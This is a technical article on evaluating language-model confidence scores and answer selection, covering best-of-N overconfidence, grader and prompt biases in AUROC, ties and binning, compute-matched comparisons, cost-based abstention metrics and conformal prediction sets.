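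The result covers one small model and one threshold, and Bahuguna did not test a voting rule that used the margin. Other scores can separate right from wrong samples within a question. Bahuguna cites experiments by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut off a model's reasoning partway and let it finish again. The model reached the same answer again more often when the original solution was right than when it was wrong, with a within-question AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

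### A judge with good overall agreement can still choose badly

The same gap appears when a language model judges quality instead of correctness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

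The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice. Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best response − quality of random choice)

where each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery was 21.0%.

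Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. The overall correlation therefore splits into

r = r_between · √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is about 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, so only around an eighth of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from agreement about which response to a prompt is better. The rest comes from prompts whose responses tend to be all good or all bad.

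Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. That test used two responses instead of four, and 500 of its 7,000 pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful response. The gains were less reliable in stricter tests with four responses. Still, direct comparison recovered information that separate scores had lost, much as asking the model to choose from a list helped on TruthfulQA.

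The four responses to each prompt came from Llama models of two sizes, given different instructions, so they were not repeated samples from one model. Samples from a single model may be more alike and harder to tell apart.

### How choosing the highest score creates overconfidence

Best-of-N often reports the winning score as its confidence. Suppose four samples are each right with probability 0.5, and a scorer gives each one 0.4 or 0.6 at random, whether or not it is right. The average score of 0.5 matches the accuracy. But the highest of the four scores is 0.6 unless all four are 0.4, which happens one time in 16. It therefore averages

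0.6 × 15/16 + 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.5875

The chosen answer is still right half the time, so selecting the highest score is enough to make the average confidence 0.0875 too high. With N samples, the average highest score is 0.6 − 0.2/2^N, so drawing more samples widens the gap between confidence and accuracy towards 0.1.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can become overconfident when it is used to choose among samples. Suppose the model's samples are all right on half the questions and all wrong on the other half. Each right sample independently has an 80% chance of scoring 0.8 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.2, and these chances are reversed for wrong samples. For a single random sample, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. But if we draw four samples per question and choose the one with the highest score, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four wrong samples scores 0.8. Among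 chosen answers with a score of 0.8, only 63% are right.

Selection doesn't always have this effect. If the scores work the same way but each sample independently has a 0.5 probability of being right, choosing the highest score raises accuracy to 0.7625, exactly the average winning score. The table also shows the average fresh score, which a scorer with the same error rates gives the chosen answer without using the first score.

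| Case, with four samples | Accuracy | Average winning score | Average fresh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unrelated to correctness | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.500 |
| Calibrated scores, samples all right or all wrong | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.500 |
| Calibrated scores, samples right independently | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

In the first two cases, the sample wins because its score is too high by chance. A new, independent score is no more likely to be too high for that sample than for any other, so the average new score equals the accuracy and the bias disappears.

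In the third case, the fresh score is too low because it is calibrated for random samples, which are right half the time, whereas the first score has already selected better ones. Fitting the rescaling to the selected answers on labelled questions would correct the average in all three cases, provided the number of samples per question is the same as in actual use.

Rescoring removes only the errors that the new score doesn't share with the old one. In the first case, suppose the new score repeats the old one with probability r and is otherwise independent. Its average is then 0.5 + 0.0875r, so at r = 1 the whole bias remains. Computing P(True) twice with the same prompt is close to the r = 1 case. P(True) is a computed probability rather than a random draw, so "1912." would score about 0.80 both times. Rewording the prompt might change the score slightly, but if the model has learned the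 false claim that Scott's party was first, it will probably still give the answer a high score. A second model helps only to the extent that it hasn't learned the same false claim.

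## What makes a comparison between methods unfair?

Published comparisons often disagree about which method is best. For example, P(True) was the most useful score in tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues but ranked answers slightly worse than chance in tests by Sakai and colleagues. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from how the methods were tested, because the choice of questions, grader, prompt, sampling settings or budget can favour one method.

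### Questions with several correct answers

Using vote share as a confidence score treats every disagreement between samples as doubt, so the score is too low when samples disagree because several answers are right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a model that is right in 18 of 20 samples on each of two questions. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it answers acetaminophen all 18 times, so the vote share is 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Acetaminophen's vote share is then only 0.3, and even ibuprofen, which a majority vote would return, has a share of only 0.6.

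To measure this effect, they built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions in six domains, including awards, political offices and rivers. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six correct answers. Questions in the same domain share templates. For example, one template asks for a person who received a given award between two given years, and a wider range of years allows more correct answers. The table shows, in percent, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B and its average confidence as measured by three of the 15 methods tested.

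| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

As the number of correct answers grew, accuracy rose and agreement fell. On questions with one correct answer, average agreement was 3.3 points above accuracy, and P(True) was 31.2 points above it. On questions with six, agreement was 25.8 points below accuracy, and P(True) was 13.7 points above it. Judged by this gap, agreement is better on questions with one correct answer and P(True) is better on those with six, even though P(True) hardly changed.

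Mixing single-answer and multiple-answer questions also harms ranking, because a right answer to a question with six correct answers can get less agreement than a wrong answer to a question with one. The AUROC of agreement fell from 80.2% on single-answer questions to 75.3% on the full mixture. The AUROC of P(True), which questions the model a second time, fell slightly more, from 72.9% to 66.7%, although Wang, Ni and colleagues describe such methods as more stable.

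As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement between samples fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model can probably produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them. Comparing agreement across model sizes can therefore make a model look worse because it gives a wider range of correct answers.

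One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled texts instead of using the share of one answer. This raised AUROC on the mixture to 76.7%. The sum is the same for every answer to a question, so it can help a system decide whether to answer but not which answer to give. MACE's questions are short and formulaic, and the size of the effect on ordinary questions is unknown.

### When the grader and the score depend on the same thing

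Random grading errors make every method look worse, but they don't have to change the order. Suppose all methods score the same answers, and the grader's errors are unrelated to the scores. Let α be the fraction of answers marked right that really are right, and β the fraction of answers marked wrong that really are right. Then

measured AUROC = ½ + (α − β) · (true AUROC − ½)

Independent errors shrink every method's distance from chance by the same factor, so a large enough test still ranks the methods correctly. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also notes that such errors affect all methods equally in the limit.

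A comparison can be unfair if the grader's errors are related to the confidence scores. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that anything influencing both the grader and the confidence score biases AUROC. Their main example is answer length.

Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are shared and the same fraction for the reference. Several studies, including Kuhn and colleagues', used a threshold of 0.5 for counting an answer as correct. The table applies this rule to the four correct wordings from the South Pole example, with "1911" as the reference.

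| Text of the sample | Sequence likelihood | ROUGE-L F1 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911." | 0.22 | 1.00 | right |
| "14 December 1911." | 0.08 | 0.50 | right, just |
| "It was in 1911." | 0.10 | 0.40 | wrong |
| "Amundsen reached it on 14 December 1911." | 0.02 | 0.25 | wrong |

The grader marks longer answers wrong because of their extra words, even when they are correct. Sequence likelihood also tends to fall with length, so it is rewarded for assigning low confidence to these correct answers.

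In a larger example, a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are right. A score that gives every short answer 0.8 and every long one 0.4 has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks half of the right long answers wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65. A second score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly has a true AUROC of 1.00, but the same grading errors lower its measured AUROC to 0.86, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.50 to 0.21.

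Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight confidence methods, four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Baselines that used only the answer's length looked competitive when the grader compared words or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answer against the reference. On 450 answers that people also marked, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the human marks.

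ROUGE-L recall divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference alone, so it doesn't penalize long answers. But an answer that lists several guesses also counts as correct if one of them is right.

Language-model judges can also introduce bias. If one model both grades the answers and supplies P(True), it may mark as correct the same false claims that it scores highly, which would inflate the AUROC of P(True). Xia and colleagues used the same model to answer the questions and grade the answers. Santilli and colleagues expect this problem to be limited because good judges rarely err, but they recommend checking any judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

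Researchers can also favour a method, even unintentionally, through their choice of grader. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that deliberately picking graders to suit a given method could lift it into the top three.

### Reading the same score in a different prompt

The likelihood of an answer depends on all the text before it, so the same answer can get a different score after a different prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested whether this affects comparisons between likelihood and stated confidence. They prompted five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a guess and the probability that it was correct, on each of four datasets, including TruthfulQA. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized likelihood after several prompts,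 including the original prompt and the question alone.

| Average over 20 combinations | Likelihood after the bare question | Likelihood in the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than likelihood with the first prompt and worse with the second. Changing the prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and 8 under ECE, counting only changes where the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero with both prompts. Without that requirement, the better signal changed in 13 combinations under AUROC and still 8 under ECE. The prompt also had an effect in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the effect was weaker in models without instruction tuning.

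Likelihood had nearly the same ECE in both settings, but its errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20.

Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt told the model to give only a short guess, without asking for a probability, stated confidence went from leading by an average of 0.153 AUROC to trailing by 0.019. A study therefore needs to report its full prompt, not just whether the prompt asked for confidence. If a system uses likelihood to decide whether to give its answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing that likelihood with the prompt that produced the answer.

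Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. On TriviaQA, models' confidence in the dataset's main form of a correct answer was 11.4 points higher than in the first alternative listed, but only 7.4 points higher than in a plausible wrong answer. This matters after a majority vote because the winning answer may have several wordings, and the researcher must choose which one the model rates.

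### Ties and bins with four samples

With four samples, the vote share of the returned answer can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. Suppose the results on 100 questions are as follows.

| Vote share | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

An incorrect rule for ties can reverse a comparison between vote share and a score such as P(True), which rarely produces exact ties. With 77 right and 23 wrong answers, there are 1,771 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher vote share in 1,149 of them, the wrong answer in 229, and the two tie in 393. The correct rule gives each tie half credit, which makes the AUROC of vote share 0.76. Giving ties no credit would make it 0.65, and giving them full credit would make it 0.87. Either change would hardly affect the AUROC of P(True).

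Ties cause a similar problem for accuracy–coverage curves. At 10% coverage, the system answers ten of the 50 questions that had unanimous votes. If a program keeps tied answers in the order of the data file, accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if the five wrong answers come first, to 100%. The average over all random orders is 90%. Kim and Kang give ties half credit in AUROC and average over random orders in AURC, so file order affects neither metric.

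In practice, a threshold on vote share allows only four nonzero coverages in this example (50%, 70%, 90% and 100%), and accuracy is at most 90% at each of them. If the system needed 95% accuracy, vote share alone could not provide it, though a finer score might.

The choice of ECE bins matters too. If each possible share has its own bin, ECE is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095

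With four bins of equal width, ECE depends on which bin a share on a boundary goes into. If it goes into the lower bin, each share still has its own bin and ECE is unchanged. If it goes into the upper bin, 0.75 and 1.00 go into the same bin. The unanimous answers are overconfident and those with a share of 0.75 are underconfident, so their errors partly cancel and ECE drops to 0.055. Giving each possible share its own bin avoids this.

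The choice of bins seems to matter less for scores that take many values. In Kim and Kang's tests, the better signal changed in 8 combinations with either 5 or 50 bins. Switching to three other ways of estimating calibration error changed the difference between the signals by at most 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 for changing the prompt.

Counting every tied vote as wrong, as Sakai and colleagues did, makes voting look less accurate than breaking ties at random would. The difference is largest with few samples.

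### Temperature and beam search

Methods based on agreement can look better or worse depending on the temperature the researcher picks. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested this with four models and four datasets. They graded one answer per question, drawn at temperature 0.1, and used five further samples at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 to estimate uncertainty. No temperature was best for every model or dataset. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. With Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 1.0.

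Tuning methods unevenly can reverse their ranking, as the results for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA show. Naive entropy measures the spread of the sampled texts without grouping them by meaning.

| Method | AUROC at its best temperature | Average AUROC at a random temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.824 | 0.728 |
| Naive entropy | 0.730 | 0.656 |

Semantic entropy is clearly better than naive entropy when both methods are tuned or neither is. But if a researcher tuned only naive entropy, it would score slightly higher, at 0.730 against 0.728 for semantic entropy.

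Cecere and colleagues chose the best temperature using the test questions, so its AUROC is an optimistic standard for comparison. Across all their tests, AUROC was on average 5.34% lower in relative terms with a fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets, and 5.85% lower with a random temperature. Drawing each of the five samples at a different temperature reduced the shortfall to 3.77% without any tuning. However, the share of these samples that give a particular answer doesn't estimate that answer's probability at any single temperature.

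A method can generate its texts by random sampling or by beam search. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and found that 30–50% of the short samples repeated an earlier one. The number of repeats gives only a rough estimate of how probable an answer is. Beam search keeps the M most probable partial texts at every step and ends with M different texts whose probabilities are known. The confidence in an answer is the total probability of the texts that agree with it, divided by the total probability of all M texts.

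In the paper's illustration, a model is asked who sang "Thriller". Michael Jackson is the answer in two of five random samples, a vote share of 0.4. Beam search finds "Michael Jackson" with a probability of 0.39 and "M. Jackson" with 0.19, which add up to a confidence of 0.58.

Beam search is deterministic, but it ignores every text outside the beam. If the M texts in the beam cover a fraction m of the total probability, its error is (1 − m) · |d|, where d is the average disagreement with the answer inside the beam minus the average outside it. With M random samples, the typical error is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of a sample's disagreement with the answer. Beam search is more accurate when (1 − m) · |d| is less than σ/√M.

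Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search with ten texts always has a lower error than ten random samples if its texts cover more than 84.2% of the probability, as they did for 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions. This guarantee appears to be wrong. Suppose the beam covers 90%, all of its texts agree with the answer, and all the texts outside it disagree. Beam search then has an error of 0.10, while ten random samples have a typical error of √(0.09/10), or 0.095. The case for beam search therefore depends on their experiments, in which they report consistent improvements across six question-answering datasets with short answers.

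A comparison is unfair if it tests a new confidence formula on candidates from beam search but tests competing formulas on random samples. Any difference in AUROC could then come from either the candidates or the formula.

### Methods that use more tokens

When a method that draws eight samples is compared with a single sample, any difference in results reflects both the method and the extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) separates these two effects for best-of-8, in which the model reads its eight solutions and picks one. The tests used three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500.

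For the baseline, Mirzaei stored 16 samples per question and repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes to measure the accuracy and token cost of majority voting at each size. Mirzaei then interpolated between sizes to estimate the accuracy of a vote that generates exactly as many tokens as best-of-8. The last two columns below show majority votes, first over the eight solutions the model had to choose from and then at equal token cost. All figures are accuracies in percent.

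| Model and benchmark | One sample | Best-of-8, model picks | Vote on the same eight | Vote at equal token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 54.8 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 66.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 73.7 |

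Best-of-8 beats a single sample in four of the six tests but loses to a vote that uses the same amount of compute in all six. Three of those losses are significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in each setting. Comparing best-of-8 with a vote on the same eight solutions is cleaner, because only the final choice differs. In that comparison, the model's pick scored 5.3 to 17.3 points lower than the vote for the two smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.3 and 2.0 points lower, which could be due to chance.

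Even the two votes, which both use about eight samples, differ by up to 3.2 points. Much of that difference probably comes from random variation in the samples, so giving each method its own samples adds noise to a comparison.

Counting only generated tokens also favours best-of-8, because it leaves out the eight full solutions the model has to read before choosing. When Mirzaei included input tokens, the deficit for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

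The result for the largest model is less certain because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some of the longer MATH-500 solutions. Best-of-8 trailed the equal-compute vote by 2.4 points on all questions, but led it by 2.7 points on the 109 questions that every method finished. The smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time, so a different prompt or a separate P(True) score for each solution might work better.

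### What rescaling on held-out data can repair

Srey and colleagues showed that fitting a function on held-out questions with known answers can greatly reduce ECE. Rescaling only one method this way therefore gives it an advantage that comes from the labelled data. A fair comparison rescales all the methods with the same data and procedure, or none of them.

Rescaling can't make a score better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When Kim and Kang fitted a separate rescaling for each prompt, likelihood still had an average Brier score of 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 in the original prompt. The answers and marks were the same, so the remaining difference must come mainly from how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Applying the function fitted for one prompt to scores from the other worsened the Brier score in all 20 combinations, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

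Some kinds of rescaling can also change the ranking. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sorts the held-out answers into bins by score and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence. Suppose 80% of the held-out answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 were right but, by chance, only 75% of those with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were. A new answer with a raw score of 0.85 would then rank below one with 0.75. Answers in the same bin would tie. Computing AUROC from the raw scores avoids both the reversals and the ties.

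A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores also leaves the answers of best-of-N and plain majority voting unchanged. It can change the answer chosen by confidence-weighted voting, because it changes the weights.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following procedure avoids most of these problems.

1. Store one pool of samples for each question, along with the prompts and token probabilities, and give every method the same samples. To compare ways of choosing an answer, apply each to this pool. To compare confidence scores, fix the chosen answer first and have every method score it.

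2. Match the methods by total cost, including the tokens used to criticize, compare or rate answers. Use a majority vote at the same cost as a baseline wherever answers can be matched. Report input tokens too if a method rereads long solutions.

3. Use separate questions to choose temperatures, vote weights and thresholds and to fit any rescaling. Give each method the same opportunity for tuning. Choose the grader before looking at the results and check a sample of its marks by hand, including both short and long answers.

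4. Resample whole questions in pairs to estimate uncertainty. Draw as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and compute the difference between the two methods on that set. Repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Keeping both methods on the same questions removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. This interval doesn't cover the luck of the stored samples, so repeat the main comparison with a fresh pool if possible.

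5. Report accuracy beside every confidence metric, along with the tie rule and the ECE bins. If two methods return different answers, their AUROCs describe different sets of errors, so the more accurate method can have the lower AUROC, as when PaLM-2 revised its answers on TruthfulQA.

The test also needs enough questions for the effect it is meant to find. In Mirzaei's paired comparisons with 150 questions, the median standard error was 2.6 points, so they could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test would need about 4,000 questions for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors.

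## Which metric suits which use?

The ranking of methods can change with the metric, even in a fair test, as it did for methods A, B and C. The best metric depends on how the system uses its answers and confidences, and on how much harm a wrong answer causes.

### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of

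p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > c/(1 + c)

If errors carry no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. At c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and at c = 9 it is 0.9. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent scheme in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t = c/(1 + c). They find this scheme easier to understand, because if abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

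The table shows the rule applied to the three methods. Method A assigns 0.7 to every answer and method C assigns 0.9, while method B assigns 0.9 to its right answers and 0.4 to its wrong ones. The scores are averages per question.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
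| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 1, A and C answer everything, while B withholds its four wrong answers. At c = 5, A abstains on every question, while C still answers all ten and loses 5 points for its one error. C scores 0.9 − 0.1c while it answers, and B scores 0.6 over most of the range, so they are equal at c = 3. C is the better method when the penalty for an error is less than the value of three right answers, and B is better above that until c = 9, where both stop answering.

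B's scores at c = 0.5 and c = 10 show why applying the threshold directly requires calibrated confidence. At c = 0.5, B gives four wrong answers because its stated confidence in them, 0.4, is above the threshold. At c = 10, it withholds six correct answers because its stated confidence in them, 0.9, is below the threshold of 0.91. Rescaling B's confidence so that 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.4 becomes 0 would give it a score of 0.60 in every row.

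Between c = 2/3 and c = 9, though, B's miscalibration does no harm. Both of its confidence values are on the correct side of the threshold, so it makes the same decisions as a perfectly calibrated version. ECE also counts gaps far from the threshold, so a high ECE doesn't always mean bad decisions.

A system that answers a fixed share of questions needs only a good ranking. Suppose a company's staff can handle 40% of the questions and the system must answer the rest. The system sorts its answers by confidence and gives the 60% with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. B is then right 100% of the time, C 90% and A 70%, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores would change that. With labelled questions, a developer can also try every cutoff on the raw score and keep the one with the best average payoff. This calibrates the score only at that cutoff, which is enough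 if the penalty for an error never changes.

### Matching the metric to the use

| Use | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every question needs an answer | Accuracy | treats all errors alike |
| The system chooses among samples | Final accuracy, with WQD to explain it | small gains need large tests |
| The system answers a fixed share of questions | Accuracy at that coverage | falls if the questions get harder |
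| The system must reach a fixed accuracy | Coverage at that accuracy | depends on a threshold fitted to noisy data |
| People or programs use the number itself | Brier score and ECE | neither is enough alone |
| Nobody yet knows how the system will be used | Selective-AUC | averages over coverage levels nobody would use |

When a program must fill in every row of a table, its accuracy determines how useful the table is. If someone will check the doubtful rows later, it also matters how well the program marks those rows, which accuracy doesn't measure.

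Systems that choose among samples should also be judged mainly by their final accuracy, compared with a majority vote over the same samples. Althoubi argues that confidence signals should be evaluated on decisions instead of discrimination. In that study, output length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, yet no method of weighting votes reliably beat plain voting. WQD is closer to the decision than AUROC, but a high WQD doesn't guarantee a correct choice. Suppose five of ten samples are right, and each of them scores higher than four of the wrong samples but lower than the fifth. The right sample scores higher in 20 of the 25 right-wrong pairs, which gives a WQD of 0.80, but best-of-10 still returns a wrong answer. However, because WQD uses many pairs per question, it can reveal a useful score in a test too small to detect a gain in accuracy.

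For abstention, the best metric depends on which quantity the user has fixed. If limited staff time fixes the share of questions the system must answer, the metric is accuracy at that coverage. This accuracy may not hold if future questions differ from the test questions. If they are harder, the system still answers the same share and makes more errors. A system with a threshold on calibrated confidence would answer fewer of the harder questions, but its staff would have an unpredictable amount of work.

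If accuracy is fixed instead, the metric is coverage at that accuracy. If the required accuracy is 90%, method C can answer every question, B can answer 60% and A can't answer any. At 95%, B can still answer 60%, but C can't answer any. The metric can jump like this because a small change in the requirement may rule out a whole group of answers. It also tends to be too high if the researcher chooses the threshold and measures coverage on the same questions. When 95 of 100 answers above a threshold are right, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 92%. Choosing the threshold on separate questions removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy.

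The Brier score and ECE are useful when a decision depends on the confidence value itself, for instance when a doctor reads "80%" or a program multiplies the confidence by the loss from an error. A and C would do well on ECE alone, even though their constant confidence tells a doctor nothing about a particular case. The Brier score penalizes that lack of information, but it also depends on accuracy, so it works best for comparing confidence scores on the same answers.

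### When the operating point is unknown

A developer who publishes a method usually doesn't know which coverage its users will need. Selective-AUC handles this by weighting every coverage level equally, though few users will want exactly that weighting. With ten questions, C narrowly beats B on selective-AUC, although B is more accurate at every coverage up to 60% and C is more accurate from 70% up.

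Restricting the area to the coverage levels somebody might use can reverse a comparison. Over coverages of 80%, 90% and 100%, A averages an accuracy of 0.700 and B averages 0.672, even though A's confidence is constant. A developer who expects most questions to be answered should report the area over that range and state the range.

Users may instead know roughly how much an error costs, without knowing what coverage that implies. In that case it makes more sense to average over thresholds. Take the scheme in which abstaining earns t, let q be the stated confidence and z the mark (1 or 0), and have the system answer whenever q is greater than t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 for the fraction q of thresholds at which the system gives it, and an average of (1 + q)/2 for the others. A wrong answer earns points only when the system withholds it.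 The expected scores are

right answer: q + (1 − q²)/2

wrong answer: (1 − q²)/2

and both are equal to ½[1 + z − (q − z)²]. The average over all questions is therefore

½(1 + accuracy − Brier score)

Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy gives a single number that is higher when answers are more accurate and confidence is better calibrated. The result is 0.745 for A, 0.765 for B and 0.905 for C.

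In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the same combination to train models. They note that rewarding only correctness doesn't penalize guessing and often harms calibration, so they add a Brier term to the reward. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². It is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

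Weighting all thresholds equally is as arbitrary as weighting all coverage levels equally. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer. C leads B so clearly because B is better only for thresholds between 0.75 and 0.9. These make up 15% of the range, but they may be among the few that matter to a hospital.

### When some errors cost more than others

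Using a single cost c also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested that assumption on 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist labelled each wrong option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. The table shows average results for 34 models, as percentages of all questions. The last column gives dangerous errors for which the model's repeated samples agreed strongly, scoring at least 0.80 on an entropy-based scale.

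| Information given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous errors with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Passages from one search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Evidence written by clinicians | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the evidence, so the last row is an upper bound. Of the two kinds of search, the multi-step one is more accurate but makes slightly more high-risk errors. Suppose a right answer scores +1, an ordinary error −1 and a high-risk error −H. The multi-step search then scores higher until H reaches about 7. That figure is rough because it depends on a difference of 0.7 points in high-risk errors.

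The gap is wider for a system that abstains when its samples disagree. With a cutoff of 0.80, the multi-step search would let through 40% more dangerous errors than the single search (8.0 against 5.7), because the model's samples agreed more often on the wrong answer.

The abstention rule can account for some errors being more harmful than others if someone can estimate the harm for each question. An error about a common term might do as much harm as a right answer does good, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If missing a brain bleed does 19 times as much harm, the threshold for that question is 0.95. Confidence would then have to be calibrated on the dangerous questions in particular, which a low ECE over the whole test doesn't establish.

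### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

A system that is unsure can also return several candidate answers instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction is a way to choose how many to return, with a guarantee on how often the set contains a right answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) builds the sets from repeated samples, so the method doesn't need access to token probabilities.

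The method starts with n labelled questions. For each one, it samples the model several times, ranks the distinct answers by how often they occur and records the rank of the right answer. It then sorts the n recorded ranks and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that rank is M, the system returns the M most common answers to each new question, so that the returned set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

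Suppose that on 99 labelled questions, the right answer ranked first 80 times, second 12 times and third four times, and never appeared among the samples for the other three. The questions are sorted by that rank. For a 90% guarantee, the method uses the rank at position 90, which is 2, so it would return both 1911 and 1912 for the South Pole question. For an 80% guarantee, it uses the rank at position 80, which is 1, so it would return only 1911. It cannot give a 98% guarantee, because the right answer to the question at position 98 never appeared among the samples.

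If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, then by symmetry its rank is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is no higher than the rank in position 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if vote share is badly calibrated or the model makes systematic errors, though a weaker model needs larger sets.

The symmetry is an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from one stream of questions meet this condition. The condition fails if users start asking harder questions, or if the developer changes the model or the prompt after collecting the labels. The guarantee also assumes that the grader's marks are correct.

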